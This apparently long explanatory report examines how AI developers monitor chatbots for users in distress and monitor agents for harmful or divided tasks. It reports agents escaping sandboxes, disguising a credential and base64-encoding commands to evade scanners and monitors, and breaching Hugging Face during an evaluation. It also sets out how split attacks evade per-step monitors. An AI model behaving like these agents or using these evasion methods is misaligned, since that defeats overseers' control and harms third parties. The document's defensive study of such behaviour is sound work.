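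The estimates themselves are uncertain for the same reason. If a classifier flags 15 users in 10,000 and its false-positive rate is 0.1%, about ten of the 15 are false alarms. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures substantially. It accepts some false positives to get useful recall, but does not publish its classifiers' false-positive rates or recall. The compliance scores in the table measure how well the model answers, not how many people in distress a monitor finds.

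Monitors also have no sharp line to detect. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's responses in these areas were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A monitor that perfectly reproduced one clinician's judgements could therefore appear wrong about a quarter of the time when another clinician checked it. Reactor operators can calibrate their power readings against the plant's heat output, whereas the reference for distress is expert opinion.

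### The Raine lawsuit and flags without intervention

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, are suing OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image in real time and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, including 181 that scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The family says the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. They also say that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations for such patterns, and that its systems never stopped a conversation. No court has tested these claims.

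If the figures are right, even a strict threshold of 90% would have raised 23 alarms, so a lack of detection was not the main failure. The complaint also alleges that the last image he uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm risk. Months of earlier messages made its meaning clear, but a score for a single image doesn't take them into account.

According to the complaint, he had a few dozen chats a day in January and more than 300 a day by April. If each chat is one message, about 1% of messages were flagged both early and late. A monitor would have shown about an eightfold rise if it counted flagged messages, but little change if it tracked their share of the total.

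OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It said in its court answer that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company also argued he had misused the product and broken its terms. The family's lawyer called this response disturbing.

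The flags and the 100 referrals could both be real. A suggestion to seek help is a response, but the user decides whether to act on it, and Platformer points out that such messages are easy to ignore. The human review that OpenAI described in August 2025 was for users who planned to harm other people.

The Raine case has moved slowly. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge grouped 12 lawsuits in February 2026, and the court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among those it covers. In August another judge appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits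 over ChatGPT's safety on 14 October. Four more private plaintiffs also sued in San Francisco. The Raine case still had no reported trial date or ruling on the merits.

One of the new suits concerns Mathias Habib, who was 15. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his family's allegation that three months of conversation about philosophy moved from Stoicism towards nihilism before he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life. He died 23 days later, and his parents say nobody had warned them. If this account is accurate, a self-harm classifier would have found very little to flag in most of the conversation.

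Delusions may be even harder to detect, because the user may not mention suicide or violence. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* covers the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Lawsuits over the two deaths allege that ChatGPT had supported his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed his estate's suit to continue alongside the one over his mother's death, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

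### Counting flags over a conversation

Developers can set a threshold for each message or for a whole conversation. They face the same choice with agents, whose individual actions can look harmless but add up to something serious.

Suppose every user sends 200 messages a week. A classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000 from ordinary users. It also flags one in 50 from users whose distress is slowly getting worse, because most of their messages look ordinary too. As in OpenAI's estimate for suicide, 0.15% of users are in distress. If the flags are independent, the results are:

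| An alarm requires | Distressed users flagged | Other users flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged message in a week | 98% | 18% | 0.8% |
| Three or more in a week | 76% | 0.11% | 50% |

Both rows use the same classifier. Even with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, nearly a fifth of ordinary users sending 200 messages a week would trigger an alarm. Requiring three flags instead of one cuts false alarms by a factor of about 160, but misses almost a quarter of the people in distress.

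The second row is too optimistic because real flags are not independent. A novelist writing about a suicide, or a nurse with questions about patients, can set off the same false alarm many times in one afternoon. Waiting for a third flag would also be a mistake when the first message describes an immediate plan. A sensible design would keep a high threshold for any single message and add a lower one for repeated signs, including a rapid rise in their number, much as reactor operators watch both the level of the flux and its rate of change.

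Counting still depends on the classifier flagging something. If the sleepless driver's messages each score zero, their total is zero. Only a monitor that processes them together can detect that he has not slept, believes he is invincible and is about to drive. Such a monitor costs more to run, and it has to retain or reread private conversations.

### False alarms, and what a flag should lead to

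How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the person flagged. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *B* the benefit of responding to a real one and *C* the harm of responding to a false one. Responding is worthwhile if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If responding to a real alarm does 99 times as much good as responding to a false one does harm, a response is justified when more than 1% of alarms are real; if the good and harm are equal, more than half must be real. Showing someone the number of a crisis line does little harm, so even a fairly weak signal can justify it. Having a stranger read the conversation is more intrusive, and a mistaken police visit can be frightening or dangerous.

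OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Referrals could also weaken monitoring, because people who expect ChatGPT to report them may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, leaving every monitor with less evidence. The size of this effect is unknown.

OpenAI has since added responses that are stronger than a crisis-line message but milder than a call to the police. By October 2025 it was moving some sensitive conversations to safer models. Parents can receive safety notifications about their teenagers through ChatGPT's parental controls, and in February 2026 OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for it to notify. These responses let OpenAI act on weaker signals. But if half the alarms are false, as in the second row of the example, half of those notifications would give a parent or friend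 false information about a private matter.

OpenAI already had human reviewers and a threshold for calling the police about threats to other people, but these did not prevent a fatal attack by a user it had banned. In June 2025 its systems flagged the user's account for promoting violence. The Decoder reports that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police and that management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but judged that the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, describes that threshold as signs of "credible and imminent planning" of violence. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised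 for not alerting the police.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026) reports the company's claim that its revised rules would have sent the case to the police. That may well be true, but it is easy to set a threshold that catches a case already known. OpenAI has not said how many people with similar messages and no intention of hurting anyone the police would also visit. Requiring harm to be "imminent" is especially demanding when the harm develops over months, because the clearest signs may appear long before the danger is immediate.

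### Remembering context in 2026

By May 2026, OpenAI was using information from earlier conversations as well as the current one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about signs of serious risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT can use these notes when a later request looks innocent by itself. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, which reduces the intrusion on privacy but makes problems that develop over a longer period harder to detect.

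In the company's internal tests, the new system gave more of the intended safe responses:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI does not give the starting levels. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave a 70% failure rate, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10%. In October 2025, OpenAI had estimated that its models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

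Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note can affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations. OpenAI also compared ordinary chats with and without the notes and found no meaningful difference in which responses users preferred. This suggests that the notes don't make ordinary answers worse, but it doesn't measure how many people wrongly have a note about them.

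Independent tests have also begun to examine how chatbots respond to users in distress. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on a benchmark from the company Mpathic, for which 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role-played conversations about suicide risk. The six models tested generally handled explicit risk better than less obvious cases, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest overall. A second Mpathic benchmark covered signs of eating disorders, including indirect ones that users presented as dieting, discipline or fitness.

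Academic researchers are also working on shared measurements. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) concluded from their own tests that chatbots need better crisis detection and more attention to the user's context, and that safety engineering matters more here than model size. Bentley and colleagues checked VERA-MH, an automated safety evaluation, against human judgement because the field had no validated automated benchmark for chatbots and suicide risk.

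Mpathic's suicide role plays last 10 to 15 turns, long enough to test whether a model connects a hint with a later request. The Raine complaint describes about seven months of conversations, sometimes with hundreds of messages a day.

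## Long agent sessions and divided tasks, where harmless-looking steps add up

An AI agent can work for days, and each of its commands may look ordinary. A monitor that judges one action at a time can therefore pass every step of a harmful sequence. Studies from 2026 suggest that it usually helps to show the monitor the whole session, or many sessions from many accounts, but this broader monitoring can miss harm in other ways and often takes longer.

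### The model that OpenAI took offline

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not shown. Previous models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment an agent works in, but this one often kept looking for a way out.

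In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that let it publish to GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other participants had already copied the idea.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem, but a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into disguised pieces, so the whole credential never reached the scanner. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A monitor that read those statements could have caught the workaround.

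OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and made sessions easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that watches the whole session for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue. A false alarm therefore causes fairly little disruption, but the user making that decision also wants the task finished.

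To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. OpenAI did not report counts, recall or a false-positive rate. The replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour, and OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to incidents like these. The test is therefore weak evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

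Some of the misses also seem more serious than "mild". In one, the model connected to other machines under its user's name without a good reason, and tried but failed to reach other employees' machines. In another, it tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI doesn't say whether it rated severity by what happened or by what could have happened.

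OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It was still adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, praised the pause but objected that OpenAI had not explained why its earlier system caught the problem only afterwards. He also argued that monitoring leaves the model's motive in place, so a more capable model may find ways around the new safeguards too.

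### Why a lower threshold may not help

The credential scanner would have missed the disguised pieces at any threshold, because neither piece looked like a credential. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a general version of this. For any monitor that sees one step at a time,

recall − false-positive rate ≤ *d*

Here *d* is the total variation distance between harmful and harmless steps. It is the largest difference in how often the two kinds of step have any one feature that the monitor could observe. Being flagged is such a feature, so no monitor's recall can exceed its false-positive rate by more than *d*. If *d* is 0.02, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% has a recall of at most 3%. Raising the false-positive rate to 10% allows a recall of at most 12%, but flagging 10% of steps at random would already give a recall of 10%.

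In their main test, Hu and Wang had three agents each contribute a harmless-looking part of a report and a final agent join the parts into a program that steals login details. They also used AgentDojo, a public set of attacks on agents that comes with its own detector. The table gives recall at three false-positive rates.

| What the monitor sees | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, main test | 0.02–0.03 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.02–0.03 |
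| One step, AgentDojo | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The assembled text, after training on harmless sessions only | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| The assembled text, after training on attacks as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the loosest setting, the single-step monitors did worse than chance, since flagging 10% of cases at random would catch 10% of the attacks. The harmful pieces apparently looked less unusual than the strangest 10% of the harmless traffic.

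The contrast between the top and bottom rows is less clear than it looks, because in the version of the main test used for the assembled-text monitors, each piece contained readable code. Hu and Wang acknowledge that a single-step monitor designed to look for code would have separated the cases perfectly. Their better evidence about strong single-step monitors comes from AgentDojo, where the detector still scored crudely divided attacks above harmless steps 82% to 84% of the time, and fell to chance only when every piece looked harmless by itself.

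Checking more steps doesn't solve the problem either, because false alarms add up over a session as they do over a week of chat messages. If a session has *K* steps, each with a false-positive rate of α, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − α)^*K*

If a monitor checks each step of a 1,000-step session with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 per step, about 63% of harmless sessions would raise an alarm. Keeping that figure to 1% would require a rate of about one in 100,000 per step, which would greatly reduce recall.

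### When the monitor sees everything and still misses the attack

Hu and Wang then tested a harder version of the attack, with its code disguised as ordinary words. A monitor that received all the pieces together, still disguised, stopped none of 50 attacks, and standard decoding tools also stopped none. A language model that tried to reconstruct the hidden program stopped six, and AgentDojo's detector stopped ten when it read the full session. Only a monitor given the type of disguise in advance stopped all 50, and a developer could not count on having that information.

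The language model flagged 76% of the attacks as suspicious, but also 34% of the harmless sessions. For a developer, such a signal might justify a closer look but not an automatic block.

Many deployed agents write code all day, so a monitor that treats code as suspicious will often flag harmless sessions. When Hu and Wang compared the disguised attacks with realistic coding work, a monitor that looked for code scored the harmless session higher about 91% of the time. Their main experiments cover attacks split into three pieces that assemble into one kind of program, and the attacker does not fully adapt to the monitor. The results may not carry over to attacks whose pieces form a plan or a persuasive message, which contains no code to find.

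Some monitors do poorly on long sessions even when the evidence is plainly visible. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. A developer who wants to monitor whole sessions therefore has to test each monitor on sessions as long as those it will read.

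Public test scores can hide such weaknesses. On R-Judge, a collection of agent transcripts for testing monitors, Hu and Wang found that a classifier given only the length of each transcript did almost as well as one that used the content. The length-only classifier did no better than chance once they matched the lengths.

### Catching a divided task in time

Looking beyond a single step adds less when the individual steps already look suspicious. For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. In some, the user divides a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. Others contain a prompt injection, a hostile instruction hidden in material that the agent reads, such as an email. A monitor that saw only the agent's latest message caught 78% of the divided tasks at a false-positive rate of 10%, far more than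 Hu and Wang's single-step monitors. Many of these agents' messages were suspicious by themselves, such as a drafted phishing email.

Pramod and colleagues also measured whether the first flag came at a useful time. Their "harm window" opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the window opens when the agent decides to send a phishing email and closes 43 messages later, when the agent sends the stolen data to the attacker. The table shows results for monitors built on Google's Gemma 4, all limited to a false-positive rate of 10%.

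| Monitor | Divided tasks caught | First flag in the window | Injections caught | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the latest message | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Reads the whole session and judges its intent | 96% | 17% | Could not meet the limit | – |
| Reads the whole session and judges the latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes relevant parts of the session, then judges them | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

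Reading the whole session raised recall on divided tasks by about 15 to 17 percentage points. But the monitor that judged the session's intent could not tell agents that obeyed an injection from agents that refused it, because the hostile instruction was in the transcript either way. Its false-positive rate never fell below 63%. Giving the monitor the same transcript but asking it to judge the agent's latest action fixed this problem.

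On divided tasks, most first flags that fell outside the window came too early. An early flag can still prevent the harm, so the timing figures understate the protection these monitors offer. But a reviewer who opens the session at that point may find only innocent preparation and let it continue. On most models, the monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the sessions in which the agent refused at the first harmful step and so did no harm.

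One language model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, and other language models marked where the harm began. Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. When they fixed the thresholds in advance, the share of divided tasks flagged inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average for Gemma. The ranking of the monitors is probably more reliable than the percentages.

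### Summaries of one user's activity

Some harms are invisible even in a complete session. If a user asks an agent to click a button on a website, the user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The difference shows only in the pattern across many sessions. In October 2024, Anthropic faced this problem when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer.

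Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe Anthropic's response in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025). A language model first summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened. A model can then read hundreds of these summaries together, typically all from one user. It writes a report on the user's overall activity, assigns a level of harm and cites the interactions that support its assessment. A human reviewer who agrees that the report looks worrying then reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

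Anthropic's staff compared the short summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. Sumers and colleagues describe the reports on users as highly reliable but give no such figures for them. The monitor also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, a harm its instructions had not listed. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst misuse it found was a small amount of advertising spam.

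If the first summary leaves out a detail, the report will lack it too, as in any cascade. The 98% figure is limited reassurance here, because reviewers judged completeness one interaction at a time, and a detail may matter only when it appears in 50 sessions.

### Clio and patterns across many accounts

Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) looks for patterns across many users, and nobody has to specify the harm in advance. A language model records the topic of each conversation, and a standard algorithm groups similar conversations into clusters. A model then gives each cluster a title and a short description, and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that an analyst can explore.

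Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. In one real case, it found a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them.

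Clio can also show where other monitors make mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation in a sample was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and raised false alarms about job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. However, the comparison treated Claude's ratings as correct, so it cannot reveal a harm that both Claude and the classifiers miss.

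For ordinary research, Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts and removes descriptions that contain private details. A check on 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters. Anthropic switches off some of these protections when it uses Clio for safety, because it needs to trace a suspicious cluster to the accounts behind it. Only a few authorised staff can see those results, and Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone.

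Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because one conversation doesn't form a pattern. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* still lists it as a tool for studying how people use the company's products. By early 2025 Anthropic was also extending hierarchical summarisation to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it has not published comparable accuracy figures for those areas.

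### Watching many accounts live

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each new request only with the centres of existing clusters of past conversations, because regrouping them all for every request would be too slow to stop an attack in progress. An ordinary monitor first gives the request a suspicion score. If enough moderately suspicious requests collect in one cluster, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together, even if they come from different accounts. About 99% of traffic doesn't need this extra check and has almost no delay.

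The system was tested on simulated attacks that split a computer-security task among many accounts. These attacks were about five times harder to catch than earlier kinds with a standard monitor at its usual settings.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
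| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests. The improvement is modest. Both monitors did worse with more harmless traffic, and real traffic probably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A refusal rate of 1.5% would also block 15,000 of every million harmless conversations, 30 times the rate of Anthropic's production weapons classifier.

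Six testers who could see inside the system attacked it for two months. They found that an attacker could delay the check by spreading related work over several clusters, and Brown and colleagues changed the design in response. The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tended to reuse variations of the same method across accounts.

Brown and colleagues cite a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers divided their work into small tasks that looked like routine security checks. Anthropic had to connect evidence from separate sessions to identify the campaign.

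### Four overlapping time windows

Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, propose combining three monitors for industrial AI, each covering a different period. One checks the present output, another looks for patterns in the recent past, and the third projects the current trend into the near future. For example, if a model's output starts to swing up and down within its permitted limits, each reading is acceptable, but the recent pattern suggests a fault.

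Only the present-time monitor had results. On 11,000 photographs of car-part welds, it caught 90% to 100% of the images that were too blurred, dark or bright for the AI to judge reliably, and 68% to 79% of its alarms were correct. The monitors for the past and future were still in development, so the claim that combining the monitors detects more was untested. Prediction may be the hardest part to transfer to language-model agents, since none of the models in *PreAct-Bench* did it reliably.

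For a deployed agent, the same idea suggests four windows:

| Window | What it can catch | What it usually misses | Delay | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | A plainly harmful command | Harm divided among several steps | Almost none, so it can block the action | Low, because the developer need not keep a record |
| Recent context | Repeated attempts to get past a block | Related steps that are far apart | Short | Low, with a brief record |
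| Whole session | A divided task, or gradual departure from instructions | Work divided among sessions, and evidence lost in a long transcript | Longer, depending on how often it runs | A full record of what the user and agent did |
| Population | Click farms and coordinated accounts | A single extreme case | Slight for most live traffic, but much longer for periodic analysis | Comparison of one person's activity with other people's |

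Some harms show up in only one of these windows, and others in several. A repeated jailbreak may show up in all four, but a click farm may show up only across the population, and a single request for a nerve agent only in the action itself. The recent-context window may capture much of what a longer one would. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, the share of requests flagged rose as a conversation grew to a few thousand tokens and then stopped rising.

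Running the whole-session monitor less often saves a lot of computation. Suppose a session has 1,000 steps of 500 tokens each. A single-action monitor reads 500,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the session so far after every step reads about 250 million, unless it can reuse earlier work. Checking every 50 steps cuts this to about 5 million, but a harmful sequence could then run for up to 49 steps before the next check. A developer could limit that risk by also running the check before any action that is hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending data outside the company.

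The windows are also less independent than they appear in the table. The live monitor across accounts relies on suspicion scores from a monitor that reads one context at a time. If every piece of a divided task scores close to zero, as in Hu and Wang's AgentDojo test, the cluster's scores may never add up to enough to trigger the wider check. Clio doesn't need these scores to form its clusters, so it could still group the pieces, though perhaps only after the attack had finished.

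Wider monitoring windows also depend on how long a developer keeps its records. If it deletes them after 30 days, it can never see the whole of a task that an attacker spreads over three months. Some records are never available. For example, Anthropic excludes certain customers from Clio even in safety investigations, including trusted organisations whose contracts prevent it from retaining their data.

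## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents before and after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's employees use its coding agent, Codex, on the company's own software, so a misbehaving agent could reach internal systems that are closed to customers. OpenAI changed how it monitors its agents several times in 2026, partly in response to serious failures. Its accounts of layered monitoring in use are among the most detailed from any developer, although most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself.

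### One reviewer for nearly all coding traffic

In March 2026, OpenAI described the monitor that read its coding agents' reasoning and tool calls after each session. Tarre reports that the monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that OpenAI used it across its standard internal deployments. OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that people received the more severe cases within 30 minutes.

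Coverage limits what a monitor can achieve, however accurate it is:

share of harmful sessions caught = share covered × recall on the covered sessions

The missing 0.1% came mainly from bespoke or local setups. This gap would hardly matter if harmful sessions were spread evenly over all traffic, but if a fifth of harmful sessions happened in those setups, even a perfect monitor would catch only 80% of them.

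The monitor found agents that had rewritten commands to get around other monitors, using base64, a standard encoding that turns text into letters and digits. Some agents had called other versions of themselves to bypass a restriction, and some had tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI thought these agents were too eager to finish their tasks, and it had found no sabotage or long-term scheming.

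The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported independently, along with others they hadn't reported. Employees probably report the most obvious misbehaviour, which a language model would also find easiest to spot, so the monitor may still have missed subtler cases. The capture-recapture formula would imply that it missed none, because the formula assumes that a case noticed by one source is no more likely to be noticed by the other.

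The monitor and the agents were also closely related models. If one generation of models began to deceive its users, a monitor from the same family might not report it. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this problem and said they ran several monitors, including older models, on each session. That probably helps, but Yang found that a second language-model judge added only about a third as much as an independent layer would.

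Anthropic also monitors its internal agents. In the same month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of a test of that monitoring. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

### The breach in July

OpenAI's 99.9% figure applied to coding traffic, but the breach began in one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. In July 2026, agents in that evaluation broke out of their sandboxes and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Diario TI, OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors for misalignment were not running in those evaluations. Misalignment means behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, such as deception or unauthorised action.

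OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident, which occurred during ExploitGym, an evaluation that asks an agent to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages through an internal server called Artifactory, which did. They found ways to make Artifactory send requests for them and also used it as a message board. Of the tasks they discussed there during the incident, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

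The agents were mainly trying to find the answers. An internal research model accounted for most of the activity, and OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to measure what its models could do.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff or monitors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left the first message on Artifactory and reached the internet, both during training | One internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
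| 4–8 July | Overloaded Artifactory, causing an outage | The security team rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and built a new message board | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–12 July | Ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and stole credentials | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters | A security alert flagged unusual use of credentials, and OpenAI began to stop the evaluation |

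The table shows that the human layer failed too, because two groups each saw part of the problem and nobody put the evidence together. Staff had seen two of the main warning signs in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault, repaired it and restarted the evaluations.

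The breach was severe and highly visible in the agents' own reasoning. One agent wrote that using a leaked login against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and potentially out of scope. A monitor like the one described in March would have had a good chance of flagging that reasoning, but only if it covered the traffic in which it appeared.

The alert on 19 July came from OpenAI's ordinary cybersecurity monitoring, which checks credentials and network activity instead of the agents' text. It came eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. Although late, the alert showed the value of a parallel monitor that uses different evidence. On 20 July OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and published its account of the new whole-session monitor for long-running agents.

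### The four layers

By 18 August, OpenAI had a new system in which classifiers passed suspicious activity to automated investigators. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI designed the system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. NDTV Profit and Diario TI summarise a fuller description that OpenAI published on 29 October. The system has four layers, numbered 0 to 3, and each uses more computing power than the one before.

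| Layer | Evidence it reads | Its task |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | The model's activations | Screen traffic cheaply, with thresholds that favour recall over precision |
| 1. Model reviewer | The recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls | Look for deception, unauthorised actions and manipulated evaluations |
| 2. Investigating agent | The agent's full history, and the results of code run in an isolated environment | Reconstruct what happened and judge how serious it is |
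| 3. Cross-check | Network logs, other system records and past incidents | Decide whether to alert a person |

In Layer 2, security investigators look for events that may need immediate action, such as an escape from a sandbox, while alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. Alignment reviewers then compare reports from many cases to find serious failures and recurring patterns. This is a reasonable way to handle mild misbehaviour that matters mainly because it keeps happening.

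This split is close to having separate monitors for severe and mild behaviour. However, both kinds of investigator work on cases the model reviewer has already flagged. They can decide that a case is more or less serious than it first appeared, but they can't find cases the reviewer missed.

The cross-check against network logs has the same limit. In the earlier example of a script copying a file to an outside server, the network log would show the transfer, but this system checks the log only after something in the transcript has raised suspicion. OpenAI's separate cybersecurity monitoring might still detect the connection, as it eventually did in July.

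The losses multiply across stages, as in any cascade. If the reviewer flags 80% of harmful cases, the investigator confirms 90% of those, and the cross-check passes on 95% of those confirmed, 68% of the harmful cases will reach people.

### Traffic that skips the probes, and alerts that wait until morning

Traffic from internal Codex use and from frontier reinforcement learning, which trains the most advanced models by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks, goes straight to the model reviewer. NDTV Profit gives the probes' sensitivity as the reason. With such low thresholds, the probes might flag so much of this traffic that they would save little work.

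For these workloads, the reviewer reads everything, so the system loses no cases at Layer 0. But the system then has no monitor that reads activations, so if an agent's reasoning and commands look innocent, the reviewer has no other evidence to judge by.

The reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window (the amount of text it can process at once). The delay therefore depends on how long the agent works between these points. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes, which would cap the delay.

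Where paging is on, high-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. How quickly a person responds also depends on where the alert came from:

| Traffic | Passes through the probes first | When an alert can page a person |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier reinforcement learning | No | At any hour |
| Internal Codex use | No | Never, because paging is off |
| Evaluations and other monitored internal traffic | Yes | During working hours |

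Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people at all hours about everything. The base rate explains why. If the company had 100,000 internal sessions a day and its whole cascade wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 as urgent, there would still be ten false alarms a day, or one about every two and a half hours, including overnight. Staff would soon stop treating alarms as urgent, as Axelsson expected security officers to do.

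Some critical alerts can pause a workload automatically. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. A false alarm would then pause a workload instead of waking someone, so the company could tolerate more false alarms.

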